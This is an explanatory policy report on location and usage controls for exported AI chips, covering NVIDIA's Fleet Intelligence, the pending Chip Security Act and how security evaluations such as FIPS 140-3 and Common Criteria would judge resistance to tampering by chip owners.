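# Testing whether location and usage controls on AI chips can be defeated

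## What are location and usage controls on AI chips, and how can they fail?

Location and usage controls let someone outside a data centre check on the AI chips inside it. An AI chip here is a data-centre processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that companies use to train or run large AI models. A location control lets an outside party, such as the manufacturer or an export authority, check where a chip is. A usage control records or limits what a chip computes, for whom or for how long. In the Chip Security Act, American lawmakers use the term "chip security mechanism" for any means of detecting that a chip has ended up somewhere it shouldn't be, including audits. A few controls already run in commercial data centres. The best known is a monitoring service from NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips. Most controls that would limit use are still designs.

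Governments want such controls mainly because export limits on AI chips are hard to enforce. The United States requires a licence for sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but chips still reach China through diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that a smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler ordered 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. In a larger case this year, US prosecutors accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro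 of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. CNAS argues that the rules have to apply to honest and dishonest buyers alike because neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who holds a chip after the sale. A chip that could prove where it is, or that could not join a very large training cluster, might let the US government write narrower rules.

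### One location check from start to finish

Preparation for a check begins at the factory, where the manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key and keeps a record that lets others recognise signatures made with that key. A small part of the chip, called the root of trust, stores the chip's secret keys and checks its firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and runs its internal controllers. In firmware signing, the manufacturer signs every firmware release, and the root of trust will not start a release whose signature does not match. The chip's other security claims all depend on the root of trust, and no lower layer checks the root of trust itself.

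Now suppose an export official wants to know whether a chip sold to a firm in Malaysia is still there.

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before, and notes the time. If the number were not fresh, somebody could record an old reply and play it back. The official has to trust that the server stands where the records put it, that its clock and its random numbers are sound, and that nobody else controls it.

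2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature. In a stronger version of the check it also signs a digital fingerprint of the firmware it is running. A signed statement of this kind, by which a chip proves its identity and the state of its firmware, is an attestation. Here the official trusts that no other device holds the same key, and that the firmware, though genuine, has no flaw that lets an operator misuse it.

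3. The server checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the manufacturer's value for a good release, and looks at how long the reply took. Since no signal outruns light, a prompt reply puts the responder within some maximum distance of the server. A slow reply settles much less, because a long cable and a congested network both cause delay. This step relies on the manufacturer's lists of keys and fingerprints. It also relies on an assumption that is easy to overlook, namely that whatever answered the challenge is still attached to the hardware that does the computing.

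4. Someone acts on the result. The official might ask the owner for an explanation or send an inspector, and the manufacturer might refuse further sales. All the cryptography is wasted if the person who receives a failed result lacks the authority to do anything about it, or learns of it after the chips have gone.

A signed attestation identifies a chip but doesn't show where it is, so delay-based (or ping-based) location verification also measures how long the reply takes. The delay limits where the responding device could be, but identifying that device still requires the attestation. In the version CNAS describes, servers in several regions ping each chip periodically, and the timings show, for example, that a chip is not in China without revealing its address or workload.

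A periodic check only establishes where a chip is at the time of the check, so the chip can be moved before the next one. The inspectors in the 2,400-chip case apparently saw real chips in the right place before the chips were moved.

### What the controls do, and where they live

A chip's location does not show who benefits from its use. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia without importing any components. The US Commerce Department's rules on this kind of remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. Enforcing them requires some information about how chips are used, which location controls do not provide.

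The simplest usage control reports how busy a chip is, but researchers have proposed much more informative ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes reports that would let a developer prove how much computing a training run used, or what data went into it, without handing over the data or the model. The paper, which draws on a 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, also considers verifying which chips a developer has connected to one another, since training a leading model requires very fast links among many chips.

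Two proposals go further by limiting how chips are used. The first would let a chip communicate at high speed with only a set number of others, so that a buyer could run ordinary workloads but could not combine thousands of chips to train a frontier model. The exporter could update the number as AI methods change. The second, offline licensing, would require a chip to have a licence to operate. A meter would count the chip's work against the licence, and the chip would slow down or stop once it had done the authorised amount. Both ideas have some precedent, since CNAS notes that some chip firms already sell "operating licenses" that let them deactivate certain chip features remotely.

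The other way to sort controls is by where they live, which largely decides what an attacker would have to alter.

| Where the control lives | What it can do | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software agent on the server that houses the chip | Report location and use | In service (NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence) |
| Firmware | Support attestation; cap speed or cluster size | Attestation in service; cluster caps for export control are proposals |
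| Silicon | Hold keys, meter computation, enforce licences | Roots of trust in service; secure meters and offline licensing are proposals |
| Enclosure around the chip or server | Show that someone opened it, or react to the opening | Familiar from other security hardware; a proposal for AI chips |
| Human inspection | Count chips and confirm the site | In service |

In the first three rows, the controls that governments can have soonest are broadly the ones that owners can defeat most easily. A manufacturer can offer a software agent for chips it sold years ago, whereas a change to the silicon helps only with chips not yet made. But a data centre's operator fully controls its own servers and can alter an agent with an administrator's ordinary permissions, while altering silicon takes a laboratory. CNAS said country-level location checks could be implemented immediately, but wanted more research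 before anyone relied on the other controls for higher stakes. It also warned that commercial security features are typically not designed to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand, a description that fits a state-backed smuggler.

### Fleet Intelligence, the deployed example

NVIDIA's monitoring service is an example of a working software control. Reuters revealed it in December 2025, and NVIDIA confirmed it the next day, describing an opt-in service that customers would install themselves to monitor the health of their GPUs. The company stressed that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. It made the service generally available, free of charge, on 11 May 2026.

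The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to NVIDIA's documentation (2026), the agent uses less than 100 megabytes of memory and less than 1 per cent of processor time. It collects power draw, temperature, utilisation, memory use and error reports, and can send them to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. It only reads data and cannot change how a GPU operates. Its source code is public, so customers and outside researchers can see what it collects.

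The service also runs an integrity check, daily or on demand, that closely follows the attestation steps above. NVIDIA (2026) explains that the agent obtains measurements from the GPU, which signs them using certificates that trace back to NVIDIA's root of trust. A separate NVIDIA service compares the measurements with reference values that the company generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

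Only the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support attestation in Fleet Intelligence. The previous generation, Hopper, gets monitoring without it, but much of the documented smuggling involved older hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced A100, H100 and AD102-series GPUs moving through Southeast Asian routes between 2022 and 2025. All of these predate Blackwell. Before the release, NVIDIA was exploring ways to bring the location feature to Hopper and the older Ampere chips, according to TRT World. Newer chips have been diverted too. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* recounts a Bloomberg report of Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre. The maker of the servers containing it confirmed that it had first shipped them to a customer in Malaysia.

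How the service establishes location is less clear than how it establishes integrity. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* reports that an NVIDIA official told Reuters the software would use the delay in communicating with NVIDIA-run servers, and would give a sense of location on par with other internet services. That is presumably precise enough to tell many countries apart but not to identify a building. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes location in terms of a "compute zone", a grouping such as a data centre, a state or a country. A newly enrolled machine appears as unassigned, and the operator then assigns it to a zone. The zone is therefore the customer's own statement about where the machine is, which may be accurate but can't expose a customer who wants to mislead.

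The difference became more important on 30 November 2026, when NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for non-US "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The company described the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. Earlier that month, Bloomberg had reported a narrower rule, under which Southeast Asian providers had to enrol to get official NVIDIA partner status. NVIDIA has not said when the new obligation starts or how auditors will verify location, according to TecnoAndroid. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that NVIDIA has not disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties either, which leaves the fourth step of the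 check largely undefined.

NVIDIA also said that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is about as many as a single frontier developer typically trains on, according to O'Gara and colleagues. That figure includes only chips whose owners chose, or agreed, to enrol them. When the tool was purely voluntary, Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to work as a meaningful anti-smuggling control because operators could decline to use it. Requiring enrolment partly answers that objection. A provider that bought 10,000 chips and enrolled 9,000 would now have to explain the gap, provided that someone compares the sales records with the enrolments. The rule is less likely to deter a shell company that intends to vanish.

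Fleet Intelligence is therefore only a reporting control. If NVIDIA found through the service that some of its GPUs were in China, it could not switch them off, as Tom's Hardware pointed out when the company first described the software. NVIDIA also does not automatically receive location data from every customer. The company says it will continue to visit customer sites after delivery, which is sensible because much of the remote evidence passes through the customer.

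### Tampering, disabling and manipulation

A control like this can fail in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

Tampering means altering the mechanism itself. For example, an operator could replace the Fleet Intelligence agent with an edited copy that reports whatever the operator wants. Attestation limits what the edited copy can fake, because the copy cannot forge the GPU's signature without the GPU's key. But the signed evidence is about the GPU, and the agent runs outside the GPU on the operator's server, so a valid result for the GPU does not show that the agent is unaltered.

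Engineers use three terms for defences against tampering. A tamper-resistant device is hard to alter. A tamper-evident device shows lasting signs of alteration, such as a broken seal, but this helps only if someone inspects it. A tamper-responsive device reacts to alteration, for example by erasing its keys.

Disabling a mechanism means stopping it from reporting or limiting. For example, an operator can turn the agent off, and the GPU will keep computing as before, because the agent only reads data and nothing in the chip depends on it. The operator can also leave the agent running and keep its results in a local file, since NVIDIA's *Architecture* page for the agent lists sending data to a remote service as optional.

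The third kind of failure is manipulation, in which the mechanism works as designed but someone feeds it false inputs. In the Super Micro scheme, participants allegedly falsified paperwork, set up dummy server shells, and shipped the genuine hardware onward after inspections. This did not require bribing an inspector or breaking a seal, because even a careful inspector would have counted the shells as real servers. Similarly, an operator can make a dashboard show the wrong location by assigning a machine in one country to a compute zone in another. Making a chip harder to open prevents neither trick. The remedy is a second source of information that the operator does not control, such as a serial number read from the running chip or a reply that arrives too quickly to have come from abroad.

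Whether an attack counts as tampering or manipulation depends on which components are considered part of the mechanism. Editing the agent is tampering if the agent is included, but manipulation if the mechanism is only NVIDIA's cloud service, which remains intact and receives false data. An evaluator therefore has to state which components are under test before claiming that a control resists tampering. Otherwise, the claim may cover only components that attackers have little reason to target.

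### Why silence is ambiguous

Unlike the other two, disabling looks like an ordinary fault, which helps a dishonest operator. A chip that stops reporting may be on its way to China, but it may also be in a warehouse, in a server that has lost power, or behind a misconfigured firewall. NVIDIA instructs operators to stop the agent before compacting its database, so even routine maintenance can interrupt reporting. The fault may also lie with the verifier. Intel's Trust Authority service relays GPU evidence to NVIDIA for checking, and Intel warns that if NVIDIA's service is slow or unavailable, the customer gets an error instead of an attestation. After a long delay, the fresh challenge may expire. A successful defence can also stop the reports, because a tamper-responsive chip that has erased its keys can no longer sign anything.

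Whoever runs the control needs a rule for missing reports, and both simple rules work badly. If the operator passes chips that stop reporting, any smuggler can defeat the control by unplugging a chip. This error, passing a chip that should fail, is called false acceptance. Failing every silent chip leads to false rejection, where a chip fails that should pass. Suppose one chip in a thousand goes silent on a given day for some harmless reason. Across 100,000 chips, that makes 100 suspects a day, nearly all of them innocent, and an inspectorate with a few dozen staff would soon stop investigating them. A grace period helps with short outages, but it also lets smugglers know how long a chip can stay silent before anyone investigates.

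Under offline licensing, a chip that receives no new licence uses up its old one and then slows or stops, so nobody has to guess why it stopped responding, and its owner has a strong reason to restore contact. But if the office that issues licences went down for long enough, honest customers' chips would slow or stop too.

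## What does the Chip Security Act ask an assessment to find out?

The US Commerce Department may soon have to decide what to do about chips that stop reporting. Under the Chip Security Act, the department would require some means of detecting diversion for AI chips sent abroad, and would later assess how well those means resist tampering. The list of things to assess can serve as a rough specification for an evaluation, although lawmakers left out much of the detail.

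The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. On 4 December Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed the day before to include it in the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) describes growing anxiety among lawmakers that this one could fail, because of divisions over the Iran war and over its cost. The House passed its own version by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December the Senate majority leader began the procedure for a larger package that might carry the defence bill, and said the text might come out that weekend (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026).

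The Chip Security Act has been much less contentious. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Eastland's sources said that it had changed very little, without saying from which version. Until the final text appears, the best guide is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the Act's sponsor, Huizenga, proposed in late June as an addition to the House's defence bill. Details could still change.

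### The requirement comes before the tampering assessment

Under the June text, the Commerce Secretary would begin an initial assessment on the day of enactment, consulting the departments of State, Defense and Energy. The Secretary would look for mechanisms that allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted or accessed a chip, analyse their costs, and recommend a set that would detect smuggling effectively at a reasonable price. The results would go to Congress within 210 days.

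Within a year of enactment, any covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country would need a mechanism that can reliably show whether the chip has gone to a "destination of concern". That means a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary names. The mechanism wouldn't have to identify the building the chip is in. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

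Two phrases limit how demanding this requirement could be. It applies only as far as it is consistent with the recommendations in the 210-day report, and it must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. A design still in development on that date would probably not qualify. Feasibility may also be disputed, since Eastland notes that an industry group that includes NVIDIA had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

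| Deadline after enactment | What Commerce does | If enacted in mid-December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Publishes proposed regulations | September 2027 |
| 1 year | Issues the final rule and requires mechanisms on exported chips | December 2027 |
| 2 years | Reports on possible enhancements, including their resistance to tampering | December 2028 |
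| Annually for three more years | Repeats that assessment | December 2029 to December 2031 |
| Up to 2 years after completing an assessment | May require the enhancements | As late as December 2030 for the first one |

The order of these steps is a weakness. The initial assessment has no explicit item on tampering, so Commerce does not have to assess how easily an owner could defeat a mechanism until a year after chips have started shipping with it. Fixing any vulnerability it finds could then take another two years. It would be hard to recommend mechanisms that "effectively detect diversion" without considering evasion, and the 210-day report must also identify research that could make the mechanisms more robust. But if Commerce is short of time, it could meet the deadline by studying only how well the mechanisms work when nobody tries to defeat them.

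The June text partly addresses silent chips. In the final rule, Commerce may, but need not, require companies to tell its export-control agency whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a destination of concern. Companies would first get a "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism, with the length left to Commerce. They would then have to report a silent chip even without evidence of smuggling, which is a sensible default.

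### What the later assessment has to cover

The assessment due after two years is much closer to a test plan. The Secretary would look for ways to improve the mechanisms already in force and examine the "feasibility, reliability, and effectiveness" of methods for stopping people from tampering with, disabling or otherwise manipulating AI chips. The Secretary could also examine any other method of preventing unauthorised use.

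The bill does not define those three qualities. On an ordinary reading, a method is feasible if manufacturers can fit it to the chips they sell, reliable if it consistently gives the right answer about honest chips, and effective if it catches or stops dishonest owners. A method can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose smugglers have diverted 1,000 chips out of 100,000. A check that catches 99 per cent of diverted chips but also fails 1 per cent of honest ones would flag 990 of each, so half of the flags would be false. A second check that catches only 80 per cent of diverted chips but never fails an honest one would flag 800 chips, all of them diverted. Investigators with few staff might well prefer the second. The bill does not settle which is better, so an evaluator would have to report both error rates and leave the choice to whoever has to act on the results.

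For each method, the Secretary must also analyse the cost of implementing it, including any effect on the chip's performance. A careful analysis would separate the manufacturer's costs from the customer's losses. For example, a software agent that uses a tiny share of a server's processor time would barely affect a customer, while a meter that slowed every calculation by 2 per cent would deprive a customer with 100,000 chips of the equivalent of 2,000 of them.

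The cost analysis includes the potential for new vulnerabilities, because any added code or reporting channel gives intruders something else to attack. Supporters of the mandates and NVIDIA disagree about how serious this danger is. The Secretary must also analyse how far each method would improve compliance, help to detect and deter diversion, and help companies keep track of their own inventories.

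The last two elements are the most useful for judging whether a control can be beaten. They are the susceptibility of each method to "tampering, disabling, or other forms of manipulation" and the estimated cost of defeating the methods "at-scale". A susceptible method can still be useful. If an attack needs a skilled engineer and a laboratory for a week per chip, a smuggler with 5,000 chips would need nearly a hundred years of laboratory time. If the same engineer can spend the week writing a program that works on every chip, the cost per chip is trivial. A demonstration on a single chip establishes susceptibility but not the cost at scale, so an assessment needs both findings.

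The estimate also has to include ways to "otherwise circumvent" the methods. A smuggler who buys chips through a shell company may circumvent a control without tampering with them, and a purely technical estimate would miss that.

Read literally, the Chip Security Act requires an assessment of methods that protect chips from manipulation. It is less clear that Commerce must also examine the location check or the audit it has already required. The assessment is surely meant to cover them, since its purpose is to improve them, and the Secretary could include them under the heading of other methods. The definition of a covered product includes certain computers as well as the chips inside them, so it is reasonable to treat a server and the agent running on it as within scope. A manufacturer's cloud service, or the office that receives an auditor's report, is harder to fit within that definition,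 so an assessment could leave out some of the easiest places to deceive the system.

### What the limits rule out, and what counts as a mechanism

The June text limits which controls Commerce would assess. Under that text, the Act may not be read as directing the Secretary to require either a location check that needs physical changes to hardware or a mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing (making a chip stop working outside an approved area).

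Most proposed usage controls would conflict with the first limit. Offline licensing and caps on cluster size, for instance, both hinder what a chip can do. Commerce could still study such controls, because the Secretary can examine any method of preventing unauthorised use, but the Act does not direct it to impose them. It is less clear whether Commerce could impose them on its own initiative. The limits concern what the Act directs, not what Commerce is prohibited from doing, and they leave the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export-control law intact.

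The limit on hardware changes covers only location checks that need a physical change. Commerce could still require a delay-based check that uses keys already in the silicon, but not a new timing circuit to make that check more precise. The limit doesn't apply to seals and protective enclosures, because they are not location checks. In practice, the limit favours location checks in software and firmware, the layers that owners can most easily interfere with.

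Commerce could also avoid electronic checks altogether, because the definition of a chip security mechanism includes periodic on-site audits or inventories and periodic "attestations". An attestation here is a company's statement that all its chips are accounted for, not a signed statement produced by a chip. The company must normally have its headquarters in the United States or be a subsidiary of one that does, though the Secretary may accept others as reliable. The Secretary must also be satisfied that the US company or its subsidiaries keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The definition also covers delay-based verification through a trusted landmark server.

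*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that one of these options is enough and that "periodic" inspections need not be random. Rehman worries that owners with advance notice will remove incriminating objects before the auditors arrive. With diverted chips, the incriminating evidence is usually an empty rack, and notice gives the owner time to fill it with dummy servers, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case. The objection is a good one either way, so an evaluator has to test inspections as seriously as firmware. For an audit, that might mean sending inspectors to a site with some fake servers and counting how many they find.

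### How the text has changed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate bill, the *Chip Security Act* (Cotton, 2025), in May 2025. Huizenga's House bill, also titled *Chip Security Act*, was nearly identical but left out the Secretary of Defense's role in the assessments. The table compares Cotton's bill with Huizenga's discussion draft (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025) and the June 2026 amendment.

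| | May 2025 | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial report | None | None | 210 days |
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Assessment of further mechanisms or enhancements | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years, then annually for three years |
| Qualities to examine | Feasibility, reliability, effectiveness | The same, plus scalability | Feasibility, reliability, effectiveness |
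| Susceptibility to manipulation, and cost of defeat at scale | Included | Included | Included |
| Limits on kill switches, geofencing and hardware | None | Included; no mandate for "hardware-based" location checks | Included; no mandate for location checks needing physical hardware changes |
| Audits and company statements | Not listed | Count as mechanisms | Count as mechanisms |
| If the assessment identifies improvements | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require those it finds appropriate |

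(The two 2025 versions also had a separate annual review of newly developed mechanisms, which the June text folds into the main assessment.)

Most of these changes make the Act less burdensome for industry. The May 2025 assessment also covered methods of verifying a chip's workload and of altering illicitly acquired chips, and both had been dropped by August. However, replacing "hardware-based" with "physical changes to hardware" gives Commerce slightly more freedom, because a location check can now use security hardware already in the chip. Scalability is no longer on the list of qualities, but every revision has kept the estimate of the cost of defeating the controls at scale, in almost the same words.

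### What an evaluator would have to supply

Because "must" was changed to "may", no result would automatically lead to a tougher requirement. The June text also sets no pass mark. A mechanism outside the listed options has to show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, but the text attaches no figure to that phrase and does not apply it to audits, company statements or delay-based checks. It asks for "detailed quantitative analysis" from a Secretary who wants to waive the requirements, but sets no such standard for a finding that a mechanism works.

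The Act also does not specify a test method. Commerce must consult hardware-security specialists, academics and federally funded research centres, among others, but it could write the entire assessment from documents and interviews without anyone attempting an attack. Manufacturers would not have to supply sample chips or source code for testing. The Secretary could demand essential information about their mechanisms, but only as part of keeping a record of where chips are and who uses them.

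The Act doesn't require an independent tester, so Commerce would also be judging its own choices. Commerce could hire one, but its budget may be limited. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying out the March version would require about $12 million in spending through 2031, or roughly $2 million a year.

The most serious gap in the June text is that it doesn't specify an adversary. It mentions threat models, which describe who might attack a system and with what means, only as an example of research that Commerce might support where necessary. Without a specified adversary, neither susceptibility nor the cost of defeat means much, because a broker trying to move ten servers and a government with its own chip laboratory could face very different costs in defeating the same control. Commerce could base its estimate on either.

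## Robust against whom, and by what standard?

Testing whether a chip is "tamper-proof" requires specifying an attacker. O'Gara and colleagues call measures tamper-proof if they make tampering impossible within the abilities and budget of any relevant attacker, so the claim depends on who counts as relevant. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, use the term for hardware that nobody could modify without destroying it, which they regard as theoretical.

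The attacker's access and time matter as much as skill. Suppose an expert needs six hours to remove a seal and put it back without leaving a mark. The seal would protect a server well against a repair technician who is alone with it for ten minutes, but hardly at all against a company that keeps the server in its own building for a year. An engineer could test a claim such as "five specialists with a university laboratory, 20 sample chips and three months cannot make a diverted chip pass the check".

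The June text of the Chip Security Act does not specify which attackers the controls must withstand. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) had already recommended that the Commerce Department identify the attackers it faces in each export setting, with help from the intelligence agencies, and choose the required security features accordingly.

### Smugglers, networks and states

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts attackers by their resources. Commercial actors, who want to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties, mostly attack a control's logic rather than its hardware. They might look for weak firmware checks or rearrange a workload so that a monitor doesn't recognise it. A broker with a few dozen diverted servers would probably belong in this group. Ansari thinks existing techniques, such as signed firmware and a properly enforced check at start-up,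 could in principle stop these attacks.

Well-resourced groups outside government, working where the authorities leave them alone, can also attack the hardware itself, though only selectively. With commercially available equipment, they can infer a chip's secrets from its power use or disturb the chip while it checks a licence. Ansari doubts that one proposed usage control, made up of thousands of tiny security circuits, leaves enough room for defences against such attacks. A network that moves billions of dollars' worth of servers could easily afford the equipment. But the people in the Super Micro case allegedly relied on false paperwork and dummy servers, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a rich attacker will choose a sophisticated attack.

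States can use specialised laboratories to edit individual circuits or reverse-engineer a whole design. Ansari thinks that even a state could not economically do this to thousands of chips one at a time. The more serious danger is a hidden weakness that a state inserts during design, packaging or manufacture, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

The attacks that each of these groups can carry out will change during a chip's working life. O'Gara and colleagues point out that electron microscopes and the ion-beam tools that can alter a finished chip are getting cheaper. An attack that only a state could carry out when a chip goes on sale may therefore be possible for a smuggling network a few years later. Chips are also getting more complex, which makes it harder for attackers to find security features and for defenders to find hidden alterations.

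An attacker's resources don't determine how much it fears discovery. O'Gara and colleagues adopt three categories that account for both. In minimally adversarial settings, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. In covertly adversarial settings, they will spend a lot but still want to avoid discovery. In openly adversarial settings, they spend heavily and don't care whether they are discovered. An established cloud company might be able to hire a laboratory but fear losing its supply of chips. A shell company that its owners plan to abandon in three months is poorer but much harder to deter, because it has little to lose.

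### When the owner is the attacker

Chip security has mostly protected users from other people. A bank that finds a broken seal on the device that holds its keys will report it, because the bank wants the device to be secure. O'Gara and colleagues stress that with a location or usage control, the user may be the attacker. An owner who breaks the seal on an AI chip will not report it, and may be the only person who ever sees the broken seal.

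This makes a good security record in ordinary cloud computing weak evidence. Years without a known breach might only mean that nobody with physical access to the chips had a reason to attack them. Ansari quotes a RAND study, which found that the security features of NVIDIA's H100 were meant for clouds shared by many customers and do not protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack. The same chip generation has a confidential-computing feature that hides a customer's code and data from the operator of the hardware, but Harack and colleagues note that NVIDIA did not intend it to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

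An owner has advantages that few other attackers have. It can work on the chip without interruption for as long as it likes, and it controls the chip's power, cooling and network connection. It can also destroy some chips while developing an attack. A network with 5,000 chips that destroys 50 of them has lost 1 per cent of its stock, and the losses might not look suspicious, because AI chips often fail in normal use. A realistic test would therefore give the attacking team many chips and permission to ruin some of them, since a team that had to return a single chip in working order would be imitating a much weaker attacker.

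### What FIPS 140-3 certifies

The best-known standard for physical security is FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules, which are devices or programs that hold keys and use them to encrypt or sign. An AI chip's root of trust does this kind of work. *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019) describes four increasing, qualitative levels of security, with requirements for a module's software, physical security and life cycle. The table covers only the physical requirements and relies mainly on two summaries by the security-testing company atsec, *FIPS 140 3 overview* (2019) and *FIPS 140 3 vs 140 2* (2024).

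| Level | Physical protection | What it means if the owner is the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | No real obstacle |
| 2 | An opaque covering or enclosure, and evidence of tampering | Opening the module leaves marks, but someone has to come and look for them |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating; detection and response when someone opens a cover or door; uniquely identified seals; protection or testing for abnormal conditions | The module can react without an inspector, and the owner can't replace a broken seal with a similar one |
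| 4 | Mandatory protection against abnormal conditions and against deliberately induced faults | The owner also has to get past defences against some attacks that leave the enclosure closed |

"Abnormal conditions" here means temperatures or voltages outside the normal range. At Level 3, a manufacturer can either build in a reaction to them or show by testing that the module stays secure under them. At Level 4, it must build in the reaction.

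*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) names IBM and Private Machines as current sellers of Level 4 devices and suggests adapting their enclosures to GPUs. It warns that GPUs give off much more heat, may have more extensive or delicate connections, and can reach temperatures that would disrupt the tamper sensors. A Level 4 certificate for a small security processor therefore provides little evidence about an enclosure around a GPU.

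According to Petrie and colleagues, the public literature suggests that the best enclosures are very hard to defeat, but it is unclear whether a state could defeat them or, if so, how much it would cost to defeat each additional device. The security levels in FIPS 140-3 can't resolve this because they are qualitative. A regulator who reads "Level 3" learns which defences a module has, but not how many days or dollars it takes to get past them.

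### The attack-potential score

Common Criteria (2022), an international framework for evaluating the security of computer products, comes closer to measuring effort. Evaluators first establish which product they are testing and where people will use it. They then look for possible weaknesses in categories such as bypassing, tampering, monitoring and misuse, and try to exploit the plausible ones. Their records must be detailed enough for another evaluator to repeat each test and get an equivalent result.

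For each weakness that remains, the evaluator reports five things:

- the time an attack takes
- the attacker's expertise
- the attacker's knowledge of the product
- the opportunity, meaning how much access the attacker needs
- the equipment

Each factor has a numerical value, and together these values give the attack potential. FMV, the Swedish agency whose certification body oversees such evaluations, lists the resulting categories as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High.

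A product can pass a Common Criteria evaluation despite known weaknesses. At the level called AVA_VAN.2, it only has to resist an attacker with Basic potential. If the evaluator happens to find a weakness that takes more than that to exploit, the report lists it as "residual" and the product still passes. At AVA_VAN.3, the next level up, evaluators look for weaknesses that an Enhanced-Basic attacker could exploit. A manufacturer's statement that its chip has passed is therefore uninformative unless it includes the level. A network with a laboratory and thousands of chips would have more than Basic potential.

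The assumptions about the product's surroundings can cause an even bigger problem. The methodology allows an evaluator to exclude a weakness from testing if those surroundings would stop anyone exploiting it. Its example is tampering, which may no longer be a threat if only authorised users can physically reach the product. That is reasonable for a bank's server room, but an AI chip's authorised user is the person an export official worries about, so an evaluator could follow the rules and never test the main threat. Before accepting a certificate, a regulator should check whether the evaluator assumed that the owner was honest.

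### Scoring an invented attack

Suppose a smuggling network has 5,000 chips with a usage limit and wants to remove the limit from all of them. After some research, it finds an attack that works on one chip at a time. Each factor in the table below has a score from 0 (no obstacle) to 3 (a serious obstacle). The attack is hypothetical, and the points are made up to keep the sums simple. A real evaluator would use the official values.

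| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it on one more chip | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Five months | 3 | Two days | 1 |
| Expertise | Several specialists | 3 | One trained technician | 1 |
| Knowledge of the chip | Confidential details that the team has to work out | 2 | Written instructions | 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited access, with 40 chips to spare | 0 | Unlimited access | 0 |
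| Equipment | A hired laboratory | 2 | A well-equipped workbench | 1 |
| **Total** | | **10** | | **3** |

Opportunity scores 0 in both columns because the network owns the chips. An outsider who had to get into a guarded data centre might score 3 in each, which would raise the totals to 13 and 6 for the same chip. An evaluator who wrongly assumed the attacker was an outsider would therefore overestimate how well the chip resists the network.

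At two days per chip, 20 technicians would need about two years for the whole stock. If the same five months of research had instead produced a program that removes the limit in one minute, finding the attack would still score 10, but repeating it would score 0.

An evaluator who reported only how much effort each attack took to discover would therefore give both the same score, even though one is a nuisance to the regulator and the other makes the control useless. The network could also sell its program to other owners, who would avoid the five months of work.

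### What the yardsticks leave out

FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria predate proposals to use them for AI chips, and they leave out much of what matters for location and usage controls.

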